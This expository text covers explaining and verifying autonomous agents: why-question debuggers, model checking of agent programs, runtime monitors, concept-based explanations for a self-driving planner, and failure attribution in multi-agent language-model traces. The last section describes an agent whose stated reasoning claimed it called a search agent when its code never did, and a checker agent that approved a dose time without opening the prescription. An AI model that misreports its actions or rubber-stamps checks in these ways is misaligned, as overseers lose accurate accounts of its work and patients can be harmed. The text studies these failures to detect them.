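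People who aren't programmers can benefit from such questions too. *Extracting and Answering Why and Why Not Questions about Java Program Output* (Ko and Myers, 2010) mentions an earlier system, Crystal, which answered questions about commands and events in an application's undo history. In laboratory studies, people with Crystal completed 30% more tasks and worked 20% faster.

### Why-questions for agents with beliefs and plans

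The record of a Java program's execution consists of assignments, method calls and branches, which mean little to anyone but a programmer. Belief-desire-intention agents have more convenient records because their programs already contain beliefs, goals and plans. Hindriks (2012), in *Debugging is explaining*, proposed using these concepts to answer why-questions during debugging. Winikoff (2017), in *Debugging agent programs with "why?" Questions*, later formally defined "why?" and "why not?" questions and their answers for AgentSpeak, a programming language for such agents.

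Both start from a trace, a time-ordered record of what the agent did and why each step was possible. Each event in the trace has an explanation that refers to earlier events. An agent might perform an action because the action's preconditions held and the agent had already selected a plan containing it. The user can then ask why the agent selected that plan, and continue back through the trace.

A complete trace can be enormous. The Java Whyline's designers acknowledged that it was unsuitable for runs of more than a few minutes, whereas a care robot runs all day. Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker (2017), in *Omniscient Debugging for Cognitive Agent Programs*, found that they could reconstruct an agent's run from its changes in beliefs and goals without storing its full state at every step. If the care robot's battery reading rises steadily from 12% to 20% between 8:00 and 8:40 and nothing else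 changes, the trace needs only eight entries for the reading and one for the switch from charging to delivering, instead of 24,000 lines.

Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *The "Why did you do that?" Button*, adapted these methods for people who use robots but do not program them. They worked with Gwendolen, another language for belief-desire-intention agents. In a Gwendolen version of the care robot, the explanation for charging would run roughly as follows:

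1. The robot charged because it had selected a plan that included charging.
2. It selected that plan because it believed that the battery reading was under 20%.
3. It believed this because of a percept, the term for information that arrives from a sensor.

An explanation that traces an agent's reasons through its program stops at the percept. Like the eight-state comparison, it therefore ends with a reading that may be wrong.

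Koeman and colleagues shorten the explanations by leaving out events that they think users will not want and by stopping, by default, at the reasons for selecting a plan and for starting to pursue it. Users can click on part of the answer, such as a belief, to ask about it. The explanations are also easier to read because a predicate dictionary translates the program's logical expressions into phrases. For example, `state(X)` becomes "the robot is in state X".

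Someone has to write that dictionary for each application, and a careless entry can turn a correct trace into a false sentence. For example, an entry that translated `battery(12)` as "the battery is at 12%" would present the sensor's reading as the battery's actual charge.

Leaving events out of an explanation also risks omitting the one the user needs. Winikoff's explanation of a step in the middle of a plan includes the success of the steps before it. Koeman and colleagues drop this because they doubt that users would regard it as part of the reason. That is sensible when a nurse asks why the robot opened its medicine tray. But if the robot must sound a chime before opening the tray and the chime fails, that failure is the whole reason the tray stayed shut. Koeman and colleagues recognise that they may have to put such steps back for why-not questions, which their prototype does not answer.

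Agents can also work on several things at once. Winikoff's 2017 method assumed that an agent finishes one plan before doing anything else. Koeman and colleagues gave each of the agent's intentions a number, so that the software could trace an action back through the intention it belonged to. Without those numbers, a care robot that responded to a battery warning while handing over pills might give the warning as its reason for opening the tray.

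Their evidence that the explanations help anyone is weak. They generated some for a program that guides an unmanned aircraft between the legs of an oil rig and showed them to the program's developers, who said the explanations would be useful to the aircraft's operators. Nobody had yet asked the operators, or checked whether the explanations helped them predict the aircraft's route or find a fault.

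Real systems also divide a decision among several programs. In his 2024 paper, Winikoff imagines an investigator asking a self-driving car why it did not stop before it hit a pedestrian. The car answers that another car was close behind and that it could not perform an alternative manoeuvre. The investigator asks why it could not, and further questions lead to the image-processing software, which had failed to recognise the pedestrian as human because the person was carrying packages.

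Winikoff proposes a separate explainer for each component, with its own record of what the component did, to make such an investigation possible. Answers would link to other components so that a follow-up question could go to the right explainer. On the care robot, the planner's explainer would report that the battery read low. In response to a follow-up question about why, the sensor's explainer could report a sudden drop from 90% to 12%.

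Why-not questions are harder in this design because the software has to work out how the other action could have happened. Winikoff suggests that each component could record the alternatives it considered, or that an explainer for the component could run it again. For example, to explain why a camera system missed a pedestrian, an explainer might rerun it on slightly altered versions of the same image. His proposal is an architecture and a list of open problems, and the crash is fictional, so it is still unknown how often the links would lead an investigator to the real fault.

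### Giving the log to a language model

A language model needs neither the fixed questions nor the dictionary. An engineer can give it the log and ask in her own words why the medicine is late. This is convenient, but the model's reply is not guaranteed to follow from the log the way a formula follows from the eight-state table. For example, the model might answer that the care robot "stayed in its dock because its battery was low after a busy night" when the log contains a battery reading of 12% but nothing about a busy night.

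An accuracy score for these replies depends heavily on how someone marks them. The care robot is useful here because its rules give the right answer in every state. It fails to deliver in seven of its eight states, so a tester could ask "Why didn't you deliver?" in each of them and compare the reply with the conditions that stood in the way:

| State | Conditions that prevented delivery |
|---|---|
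| Obstacle only | Obstacle, no medicine due |
| Obstacle, medicine due | Obstacle |
| Obstacle, low reading | Obstacle, low reading, no medicine due |
| Obstacle, low reading, medicine due | Obstacle, low reading |
| Low reading only | Low reading, no medicine due |
| Low reading, medicine due | Low reading |
| None of the three | No medicine due |

Suppose a model ignored the log and always replied "The battery read low". If the tester accepted any reply that named a real obstruction, the model would score four out of seven. If she required the complete list of obstructions, it would score one. If she tested it only on mornings when the battery read low and medicine was due, it would get full marks under either rule.

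She should therefore include rare causes as well as common ones, since a low battery is an easy guess for a robot in its dock. She could also change one input, such as the battery reading, rerun the rules to produce a consistent log, and ask again. A reply that stays the same when the cause has changed cannot faithfully explain both runs. She should count invented details separately, because a score based only on the listed conditions would miss additions such as "after a busy night".

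It is safer to compute the answer from the rules or the trace first and use the language model only to phrase it. The tester can then check the wording against a known list of conditions. She would also need to check that the model hasn't presented a sensor reading as fact, since it may still change "the sensor reads 12%" to "the battery is at 12%".

### Missing predicates, long formulas and unseen states

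A computed answer can only contain the predicates that somebody supplied. For example, the learned policy charges at a battery reading of 20% in a quiet corridor and 26% in a crowded one. With medicine due, no obstacle and a reading of 23%, the robot delivers if the corridor is quiet and charges if it is crowded. O, B and M have the same values in both situations, so the software would find two different actions under one description and could not explain either.

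The software could at least report the conflict, so the engineer would know that a predicate was missing. If it instead chose the more common action, and the corridor was usually quiet, it would state that the robot always delivers in this situation, which would be wrong at the busiest times of day. If nobody had observed the robot in a crowded corridor, there would be no conflict to report.

Adding predicates can also make explanations too long, since twenty predicates combine in 1,048,576 ways. Merging descriptions often shortens the result, as it did for the care robot, but some policies cannot be shortened at all. In the worst case, a policy takes an action whenever an odd number of its predicates are true. Changing any one predicate then changes the decision, so no two descriptions merge. With ten predicates, the answer to "When do you do this?" would be accurate, but it would list 512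 cases with ten conditions each, which no nurse or engineer could use.

Why-not answers have this problem less, because they compare the actual state with only one other. But the state that requires the fewest changes may not be the most useful one to compare. An answer that requires one impossible change, such as a corridor with no people in it all day, is less helpful than one that requires two easy repairs. Somebody would have to tell the software which changes are realistic.

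A subtler problem is that the software can give false answers if it leaves out states the robot has never visited. Suppose it observes the care robot for a month, and nobody stands in front of the robot while its battery reads low. Two of the eight states are then missing. If the software leaves them out, its answer to "When do you stop?" becomes "When there is an obstacle and the battery does not read low". This falsely implies that the robot won't stop for an obstacle when its battery reads low, which would alarm anyone who believed it.

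The software might instead fill in the missing states in whatever way makes the formulas shortest, as engineers do when they design circuits for inputs that will never occur. The answers then become "I stop when there is an obstacle" and "I charge when the battery reads low". Both fit everything the software observed, but they contradict each other when there is an obstacle and the battery reads low. A nurse who heard only the second answer would expect the robot to keep driving towards its dock when she stepped in front of it.

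Nobody has seen what the robot does in those two states, so any prediction from a model learned from observation is a guess. If the robot follows the four written rules, an engineer can work through them with O and B both true and find that it stops. If it follows a learned policy, she can feed the network made-up readings and record the action it outputs. She would need to try many of them, since "obstacle, low reading" covers every distance up to 0.3 m and every battery reading from 0% to 19%, and the network may not output the same action for all of them.

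## Using transparency to verify behaviour before deployment

An engineer who tests a care robot's policy with made-up readings learns only how it responds to those readings. If she can inspect how the robot decides, she can use a tool to check every state it could reach. Developers can then look for faults, including any that could make a resident miss a dose of medication, before the robot enters a nursing home.

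Even a small program can have too many possible runs to test. The care robot checks three conditions ten times a second. They can combine in eight ways at each check, so there are $8^{10}$ possible input sequences in one second, more than a billion. But the robot's four rules depend only on the current conditions, so a tool that examines the eight combinations covers every choice the robot could make in any of those sequences.

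### How a tool searches every state

The usual method is **model checking**, which works in four steps:

1. An engineer supplies a model of the system, meaning its possible states and the steps that lead from one to another.
2. She states a property the system should have, such as "the robot never drives with an obstacle within 0.3 m".
3. The model checker starts from the initial states and follows every possible step. It keeps a record of the states it has visited, so it never searches the same one twice.
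4. If some run breaks the property, the checker prints that run as a counterexample. If the search ends without one, the property holds for the model.

A counterexample is useful for debugging because it contains the failure and everything that led up to it.

In *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, Dennis gives an example of an agent with two rules: stop if you believe there is an obstacle, and follow the path if you believe there is a path. The property to verify is that the agent will try to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. If the programmer ranked the path rule first, the property fails in only one of the four possible cases, when the agent believes there is both an obstacle and a path. A tester who tried an obstacle and a path separately would miss the error. Dennis says that errors typical of those this approach finds involve wrong priorities when several things happen at once.

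### Checking choices rather than consequences

Dennis, Fisher and their co-workers apply model checking to belief-desire-intention agents. They don't try to prove what will happen in the world, because nobody can model the world completely, and an attempt to do so hides many assumptions in the model's code. They check only the component that makes decisions. A safety property would normally say that nothing bad ever happens:

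$$\Box\,\neg\text{bad}$$

The symbol $\Box$ means "at every moment from now on". Dennis and colleagues replace this with a property about the agent's beliefs, where $\mathbf{B}$ means "the agent believes":

$$\Box\,\mathbf{B}\,\neg\text{bad}$$

Their notation has similar operators for goals, intentions and actions, so a property can connect what an agent does with its reasons. Transparency contributes directly here because each operator refers to a record that the program keeps, whereas a neural network has no list of beliefs for $\mathbf{B}$ to refer to.

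Before sensor data reaches the agent, other software turns it into yes-or-no statements. For instance, a fuel pressure of 65.3 might become "this thruster is not broken". During the search, a stand-in for the world supplies these statements in every combination the engineers allow.

One of their case studies is a program for satellites that fly in formation in low Earth orbit. A ground station can contact such a satellite for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so it has to handle some failures alone. If a fuel line ruptures, the program switches the thruster to its other line. The team had already tested the program in a simulator, where a "gremlin" agent inserted hardware failures, and on physical models that they pushed off course. They then ran AJPF, a model checker for agent programs, on a laptop:

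| Property | Thrusters that may break | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the satellite gets a plan and the plan works, it eventually believes it is holding its position | None | 33 | 10 s |
| The same, if changing fuel lines always repairs the thruster | One | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| If the satellite gets a plan, it eventually believes either that it is holding its position or that a thruster is broken | All three | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

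Model checking found cases that the tests had missed. In one, the satellite had already abandoned a manoeuvre when it detected that another thruster had broken. In another, a thruster broke again after a successful repair. The team added plans for both. The testers had deliberately caused failures without producing these sequences, which is a good argument for exhaustive search.

### Will the medicine ever arrive?

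The care robot should have the property that whenever medicine is due, the robot eventually delivers it. In temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, this is

$$\Box(\text{due}\rightarrow\Diamond\,\text{delivered}).$$

The arrow means "if … then", and $\Diamond$ means "now or at some later moment". "Due" means that the clock reports medicine due, and "delivered" means that the robot has completed the delivery.

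Suppose the model allows the battery sensor to stick at 12%. The checker finds a counterexample:

| Check | Obstacle | Battery reading | Medicine due | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 12% | Yes | Charge |
| 2 | No | 12% | Yes | Charge |

The second state is identical to the first, so the robot can keep charging a full battery forever. A tester who watched for an hour would know only that the robot hadn't delivered yet.

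If the engineer rules out faulty sensors, the checker finds another counterexample, in which nothing is broken but the robot keeps setting off at 20% and turning back at 19%. In a third counterexample, a chair blocks the dock and nobody ever moves it.

The property does hold under three assumptions:

- Once the clock reports medicine due, it continues to do so until the robot has delivered it.
- There is eventually an uninterrupted period, long enough to finish a delivery, with no obstacle within 0.3 m and a battery reading of at least 20%.
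- If the robot chooses to deliver throughout such a period, the medicine arrives.

During the uninterrupted period, the stopping and charging rules don't apply and the medicine rule does, so the robot chooses to deliver at every check. If the longest trip takes four minutes, it makes that choice at 2,400 checks in a row. It then follows from the third assumption that the medicine arrives.

The second assumption is the main difficulty, because none of the robot's rules make it more likely to hold. An engineer could make it more plausible by programming the robot to always charge to 50% before it leaves. She would then have to show that no delivery uses more than 30 percentage points of charge.

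The property also has no deadline, so a robot that delivered today's insulin next March would satisfy it. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) suggests translating such formulas into natural language, so that people without formal training can check them against the system's requirements. A nurse would probably object to "eventually" at once. A better property would be

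$$\Box(\text{due}\rightarrow\Diamond^{\leq 30\text{ min}}\,\text{delivered}).$$

*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) studies platoons, lines of vehicles that automatically follow a leader with a human driver. AJPF could not check deadlines at the time, so the paper uses a second model checker, Uppaal, to show that a vehicle that completes the joining procedure does so in 50 to 90 seconds, given engineers' estimates of how long each manoeuvre takes.

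With or without a deadline, the proof concerns what the robot chooses given its beliefs, and those beliefs may be false. The property "if the robot believes that its battery is low and that nothing is in the way, it charges" also holds for the robot with the stuck sensor. If a broken clock never signals that medicine is due, the delivery property holds even though the robot never delivers anything.

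Dennis and colleagues illustrate the same gap with a robot that searches a three-by-three grid for a person buried in rubble. They prove that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe that it has visited every square. To prove that it will actually find the person, they have to assume that its sensors and motors work and that the person stays still. They see it as a strength that the theorem states these assumptions, because people can then examine them. Winfield and colleagues explain that the P7001 draft requires manufacturers to show safety certifiers how they verified a system. A certifier with a list of such assumptions would know to ask for separate tests of the care robot's clock and battery sensor.

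### Readable programs that are hard to check

The platoon program suggests that not every transparent system can be verified. Its plans are explicit and a programmer can read them, yet AJPF needed about 12 hours to verify an agent. That version left out two procedures for dealing with communication delays. When Kamali and colleagues added them, the number of states grew so much that AJPF could not verify any property, although the program would have been barely harder to read.

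A programming language that represents an agent's beliefs and plans makes it easier to say what to check, but it can also make the checking harder. *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (2016) examines Jason, an implementation of the agent language AgentSpeak, and identifies several design features that complicate verification. It proposes a simpler architecture with a more limited set of instructions.

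Researchers have mostly responded by checking less at a time. Kamali and colleagues left the steering and speed controllers to control engineers, who have their own mathematical methods. They used AJPF to check one agent at a time, and Uppaal to check a platoon of a leader and three other vehicles, with each agent reduced to its inputs and outputs. The Uppaal checks took less than three seconds. Kamali and colleagues also proved that the AJPF and Uppaal results can be combined. A follow-up, *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018), reused the agent program with minor changes and did not have to verify the earlier properties again.

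Dividing a system this way leaves gaps that are easy to overlook. Dennis describes a rescue rover that should go to its charger whenever it needs to recharge. This behaviour depends on two agents and a route planner, and ideally the proof would also cover the battery monitor. Her group gave each component a contract stating what the component assumes and guarantees, then used the contracts to prove properties of the whole rover. But the contract for the agent that chooses destinations covers all positions, and they verified that agent only for particular ones.

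Another objection is that the model may differ from the program that runs on the robot. If an engineer modelled the care robot's charging rule as "20% or under", the proofs would apply to a robot that charges at exactly 20%, when the real one delivers at that level. AJPF avoids this problem for the agent by running the actual program. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) still recommends it for this reason, and adds that it runs off-line, so it doesn't slow the robot down. Kamali and colleagues, however, built their Uppaal model by hand. To guard against mistakes, they extracted formulas that described the model's behaviour and verified them on the agent program.

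### Monitoring the assumptions

Engineers can also shorten a search by assuming that some combinations of inputs never occur. In *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) measured the effect on a cruise-control agent with four yes-or-no inputs: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. They assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once, which rules out 6 of the 16 combinations.

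| Inputs during the search | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Any combination | 4,906 | 32 min 17 s |
| Only those the assumptions allow | 1,677 | 8 min 22 s |

The saving is considerable, but real drivers do accelerate when it isn't safe. Ferrando and colleagues therefore wrote their assumptions as a trace expression, a formula that describes which sequences of events may occur. They used this formula to generate both the inputs for the model checker and a monitor that watches the running car.

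They then changed the program so that the car could no longer overrule its driver. The new version passed verification only with the assumptions in place. In a simulator, a driver could make the car crash by accelerating in unsafe conditions, and the monitor logged the violation at the moment of acceleration.

Such a monitor detects that the proof no longer applies, but it does not by itself prevent the crash. Developers still have to decide whether the car should record the violation, hand control to a person or switch to a fail-safe mode. Some violations are harmless, as when a driver breaks an assumption by pressing both pedals but doesn't cause an accident.

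The care robot's second assumption again uses the word "eventually", so no monitor could ever report that it had failed. If there has been no uninterrupted period by noon, there may still be one at one o'clock. An engineer needs an assumption that can fail at a definite time. If the battery normally gains one percentage point every five minutes, she could assume that the reading rises at least once every ten minutes while the robot charges, until the battery is full. With the sensor stuck at 12%, the monitor would raise an alarm after ten minutes, but she would still have to find out whether the sensor or the charger was broken.

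A developer may also overlook an assumption. *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021) notes that developers rarely document all their assumptions. Its tool, EPIcuRus, infers conditions on a system's inputs under which a property should hold, then uses model checking to confirm that they are sufficient. The tool works on models in Simulink, a common tool for designing control systems. Someone still has to judge whether the real world meets the conditions.

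Researchers are still working out how to connect checks before deployment with monitoring afterwards. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, write that traditional methods often separate the two, producing fragmented safety arguments that cannot adapt when a system changes. Sensors that are only occasionally wrong are another problem. In 2013, Dennis and colleagues hoped for theorems that would assume data are correct 98% of the time and give the probability that the agent never believes it has reached a bad state. Research on monitoring is also moving towards probabilities, as in *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026).

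### Simpler copies of learned policies

Learned policies are the hardest to verify because, even if a manufacturer publishes every weight in a care robot's network, a model checker has no short list of rules and conditions to work through. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, point out that deep neural networks can have millions of parameters and are sensitive to small changes in their surroundings. Developers also typically train them on labelled examples without written requirements, so a model checker has no property to check.

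An engineer could extract a simpler policy from the network and check that instead. She would run the network on many situations, record its actions, and fit a decision tree to the results. A decision tree is a series of tests that ends in an action. For the network that charges at 26% in a crowded corridor, the tree might test whether there is an obstacle, whether the corridor is crowded, whether the battery reading is under the relevant threshold, and whether medicine is due. A model checker could search a tree like this quickly.

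But a proof about the tree applies to the network only if both choose the same action in every state that matters. If they agree on 99.9% of checks, then at 36,000 checks an hour they would still disagree about 36 times an hour, and one of those disagreements might come when a resident steps in front of the robot. The engineer could avoid this by installing the tree in place of the network, so that the robot ran the policy she had checked. But she might lose some of the network's performance, and for a robot that steers by camera, a tree small enough to check might be too crude to use.

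A decision tree extracted from a policy can be accurate enough to explain the policy but not to verify it. *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021) describes how researchers applied decision-tree learning to a robot's generated navigation policies to explain what the robot decides at a particular location. Such a tree can help people even if it is occasionally wrong, but a single wrong case can invalidate a proof.

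Other researchers keep the network and verify the system around it. Păsăreanu and colleagues take an assume-guarantee approach, in which engineers prove that the system is safe if the network meets certain conditions. *ScenicProver* (2025) gives probabilistic guarantees and requires only that engineers can simulate the environment. It covers only finite runs and leaves guarantees over unlimited time to future work. For a care robot with a learned policy, *ScenicProver* could support a claim that the robot very probably completes a delivery within an hour, but not that it will always stop for an obstacle, however long it remains in service.

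## Debugging learned planners and language-model agents

A plan editor can highlight the care robot's charging rule because someone wrote that rule. A learned policy has no written rules to highlight. An engineer can record every number that passes through the network, but the numbers are unlabeled, so she has to work out which of them, if any, represent a low battery or a crowded corridor. She may misidentify them, a problem that doesn't arise with the care robot's four written rules, because she already knows what each one is about.

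Agents built on language models are harder to debug than they look from the readable text they produce. None of that text is a rule the system applied, and a long run produces so much of it that finding the mistake becomes the hard part.

### A planner that scores by named concepts

Rebuilding only a network's last layer is one way to add named concepts to it. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) do this in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* with the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which they developed at MIT and the self-driving car company Motional. The paper first appeared in November 2024, and *Nature* published a revised version in September 2026.

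They started with a neural network that plans a car's path, in four steps:

1. Perception software produces a description of the scene, $s$, which covers the car, other road users, the map and the route.
2. One part of the network, $G$, proposes candidate trajectories, $\tau_1$ to $\tau_k$. Another part, $H$, condenses the scene into a list of numbers, $h$.
3. An encoder, $E$, combines $h$ with each candidate to give a further list of numbers, $z_i$.
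4. A final layer, $R$, turns each $z_i$ into a score, $r_i$. The score is higher the more the trajectory resembles what a human driver would do, and the car follows the trajectory with the highest score.

In symbols, the planner chooses

$$\hat\tau=\tau_{\hat i},\qquad \hat i=\arg\max_i r_i,\qquad r_i=R(E(h,\tau_i)).$$

The planner was trained on 80 hours of expert human driving with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what to reward from examples of good behaviour. An engineer who inspects $z_i$ sees a row of unlabelled numbers and can't tell why one trajectory ranked above another.

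CW-Net removes $R$ and puts two layers in its place. A classifier, $C$, turns $z_i$ into one number for each of a set of named concepts, such as "Approaching stopped vehicle" or "Close to cyclist". A new scoring layer, $R'$, receives only those numbers:

$$r'_i=R'(C(E(h,\tau_i))).$$

During training, the researchers freeze $G$, $H$ and $E$ and adjust only the two new layers. $C$ learns to reproduce labels for the type of scenario, and $R'$ learns to choose the trajectory that the original planner chose. The car should therefore drive much as it did before. In simulations on nuPlan, a large driving benchmark, the first version of the paper reports a difference of less than 1% on every measure of driving. Tomov (2026), a co-author, gives the same figure for the published work in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*.

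Kenny and colleagues call the resulting explanations causally faithful, because only the concept numbers can affect the scores. Unlike a decision tree extracted from a network, CW-Net is part of the network that drives the car. But its explanations apply only to the planner with CW-Net installed, not to the original planner, which could have chosen the same trajectory for other reasons.

The guarantee also covers only the choice among the candidates. If $G$ never proposes a sensible trajectory, the car will follow a bad one even if the concepts describe the scene well. Kenny and colleagues dropped a fourth case from their track tests because its real cause was in the trajectory generator.

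There is a subtler gap in what the dashboard displays. Each candidate trajectory has its own concept numbers, and the display shows only those of the winner. Suppose a care robot with a learned policy had a network like CW-Net. The corridor is crowded, the battery reads 23%, medicine is due, and the network scores two options on two concepts. Its score is minus 3 times the probability that the battery runs low on the way, minus 2 times the probability that a resident has to wait:

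| Option | Battery runs low on the way | Resident has to wait | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 10% | 90% | −2.1 |
| Deliver | 80% | 10% | −2.6 |

The robot charges. A display of only the row for charging would show "Resident has to wait: 90%", which counted against charging. The robot chose to charge because of the 80% in the other row. An engineer who wanted to know why it charged instead of delivering would need to see both rows. Similarly, a driver who wanted to know why a car braked instead of driving on would need to see the rows for both actions.

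### Three stops on a test track

The researchers installed CW-Net in a real car and tested it on a closed course and a private lot, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel. A dashboard showed the driver the objects the car had detected, its planned path, and the concepts as percentages. According to Tomov, Motional used an earlier, experimental planner that drove competitively but had notable gaps. This planner suited the tests because it had faults that the explanations could expose.

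The car kept stopping just before a zone where pedestrians get in and out of vehicles. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the display showed "Close to another vehicle", and there were parked cars nearby. The driver took over, moved the car further from the parked cars and switched self-driving back on. The probability of that concept fell, and the car drove off.

The driver's experiment was good but imperfect, because moving the car also changed its position relative to the zone. Moving the parked cars instead would have been a cleaner test. Kenny and colleagues also ran this test with a parallel variant of CW-Net, whose explanations are less faithful than those of the main design, so the argument depends more on the driver's experiment than on what the display showed.

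Elsewhere, the car reliably braked beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But the probability of the concept "Approaching stopped vehicle" had peaked shortly before the car stopped, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place. The two runs were almost identical. On a distance measure where zero is a perfect match, they differed by 1.12 in the concept's probability and 1.6 in the car's speed, while random events differed by more than 200 on average.

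Engineers could have ruled out the cone as the cause of the stop by moving it, even in a car with no display. The display offered a rival explanation by pointing them to the training scenes labelled "Approaching stopped vehicle", which had taught the planner to stop in situations like this one. It could not show why an empty stretch of track resembled those scenes, a limitation that Kenny and colleagues acknowledge.

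In the most interesting case, which involved a cyclist, the car stopped safely every time. Yet the probability of "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1%, and once the driver noticed this, they began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. When the researchers analysed the runs afterwards, they found that the perception software had detected the cyclist, but the planner had not used the detection and had generated trajectories that would have hit the cyclist. Separate safety rules overrode the planner and stopped the car.

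An observer at the trackside would have passed this car, because the safety rules blocked the planner's bad choice before the car could act on it. The rules worked as intended, but they also hid the planner's fault from anyone who judged the car by its behaviour. A developer who later relaxed them, perhaps because they caused too many unnecessary stops, would have removed the cyclist's only protection.

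A low reading alone would not have proved this. The planner might have reacted to the cyclist through some other concept, or the classifier might have missed a cyclist that the rest of the network had registered. The later analysis was needed to rule out these possibilities. The reading also did not show how to fix the problem. Kenny and colleagues trace it to a lack of suitable input features for cyclists, but they also suggest that the training data may have had too few scenes with cyclists or that the training penalty may have been ineffective. The corresponding fixes are new inputs, more data or a different penalty, and only one of them might work.

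### Whether a concept means what its name suggests

The first version of the paper reports that the classifier recognised concepts in scenes that were not in its training data with a mean accuracy of 54%, precision of 23% and recall of 77%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.31.

If the "Close to cyclist" classifier performed at exactly these averages and the car met 100 scenes with a cyclist, it would recognise 77 of them. It would also report a cyclist in about 258 scenes without one, so a driver who relied on the dashboard to describe the road would soon stop looking at it.

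These figures may not hold for the published version. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts, which lets it identify concepts accurately in a wide range of settings. MIT News gives no precision or recall figures for that claim.

A faithful explanation can have low precision. When the car braked beside the cone, the message "Approaching stopped vehicle" misdescribed the road but accurately reported the basis for the planner's decision. For an engineer, this is about the most useful thing the display can show, because it identifies the misclassification at the moment the planner acted on it. For a passenger, it may be worse than no explanation. More careful wording would help, as it would with the care robot's battery reading.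 "The planner classed this scene as approaching a stopped vehicle" would be a safer message.

A harder problem is that the number may not encode what its label describes. The network can learn to predict the human-supplied labels from anything that tends to occur with them. The number labeled "close to cyclist" could respond mainly to narrow streets, if that is where the cyclists in the training data were.

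Training also puts some pressure on $C$ to pass along useful information that its labels don't describe, because $R'$ has to copy the original planner's choices using only what $C$ supplies. $R'$ receives exact values, so it could use the difference between 0.61 and 0.64, which would mean little to a driver, to distinguish a wet road from a dry one. The explanation would still be faithful in Kenny and colleagues' sense, because the number would have caused the decision, but the number's label would mislead readers. Whether this happens in CW-Net is an open question.

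To test for it, engineers can change one concept number by hand, leave the others alone and see whether the car chooses a different trajectory. They can also change one thing on the road and see whether the right number changes. The team did something close to the second test when they removed the cone, and they could extend it by putting a cyclist on a wide street and then clearing a narrow one.

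The track results came from one driver with long experience, so Kenny and colleagues also ran an online study with 120 people, again reported in the first version. The study recreated the three cases. For each, one group saw CW-Net's explanation and a control group saw a generic one, and everyone rated how strongly they agreed with the driver's mistaken first idea. Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 with the generic ones, a very large difference (Cohen's $d$ of 1.58).

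The change in ratings is unsurprising, since people who read that a car stopped because it was close to another vehicle have reason to doubt that it stopped for a drop-off zone. In all three cases the driver was wrong and the explanation was right, so the study cannot show what people would do when the driver is right and the explanation misleads them. This limitation matters given the 23% precision. For the published version, MIT News describes larger online studies using real driving situations from Las Vegas, in which the explanations significantly improved people's ability to predict how a car would behave. Prediction is a better test than agreement because participants' predictions can be wrong.

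### Agents that leave a written trail

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action, carries it out and gives the model the result. It can use tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. Some systems combine several agents with different roles. Their traces contain the messages between agents, each tool call with its result, and the reasoning the model wrote before each action.

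Suppose the nursing home has three such agents copy medicine times from prescriptions into the care robot's schedule. One evening's trace might look like this:

| Step | Agent | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager | Asked the reader for the time of the next dose |
| 2 | Reader | Opened the prescription, which gives 8:00 |
| 3 | Reader | Reported 20:00 |
| 4 | Checker | Approved 20:00 without opening the prescription |
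| 5 | Manager | Saved 20:00 in the schedule |

At 8:00 the next morning the clock reports no medicine due, and the robot stays in its dock. The robot's log would lead an engineer to the schedule, and she would then have to read the agents' trace. This trace is easy to read because it has only five steps, but real traces can have more than a hundred.

An agent's written reasoning may not reflect the actual cause of what it did, and may not even match the next line of its output. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) includes a trace in which an agent wrote that it would now call a search agent with a detailed task. The code it produced only printed the task, so the search agent never received it. An engineer who skimmed the reasoning would have assumed that the search took place.

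### Finding the step that caused a failure

Since reading traces is slow, researchers have tried giving the job to language models. They first had to define the right answer. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run after somebody replaces agent $i$'s action at step $t$ with a correct one and adjusts the later steps to match. The mistake is decisive when

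$$Z(\tau)=1\quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0.$$

If a run has several decisive mistakes, the earliest counts as the cause. In the nursing home's trace, correcting the reader's report at step 3 would have prevented the dosing error. So would correcting step 4, because the checker would have seen the mistake by opening the prescription. Under this definition, the reader's mistake at step 3 is the cause. That is a reasonable convention for scoring, but an engineer might prefer to repair the checker, which could then catch other people's errors too.

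Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems into a benchmark called Who&When. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure, or roughly 27 minutes per failure. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels at first, and they settled these by discussion.

The researchers then tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find the labelled answer. It could receive the whole log at once, or receive it one step at a time until it noticed a mistake, or repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the mistake. These are the averages over short automatically generated systems and one hand-built system, with and without the correct answer to the original task:

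| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

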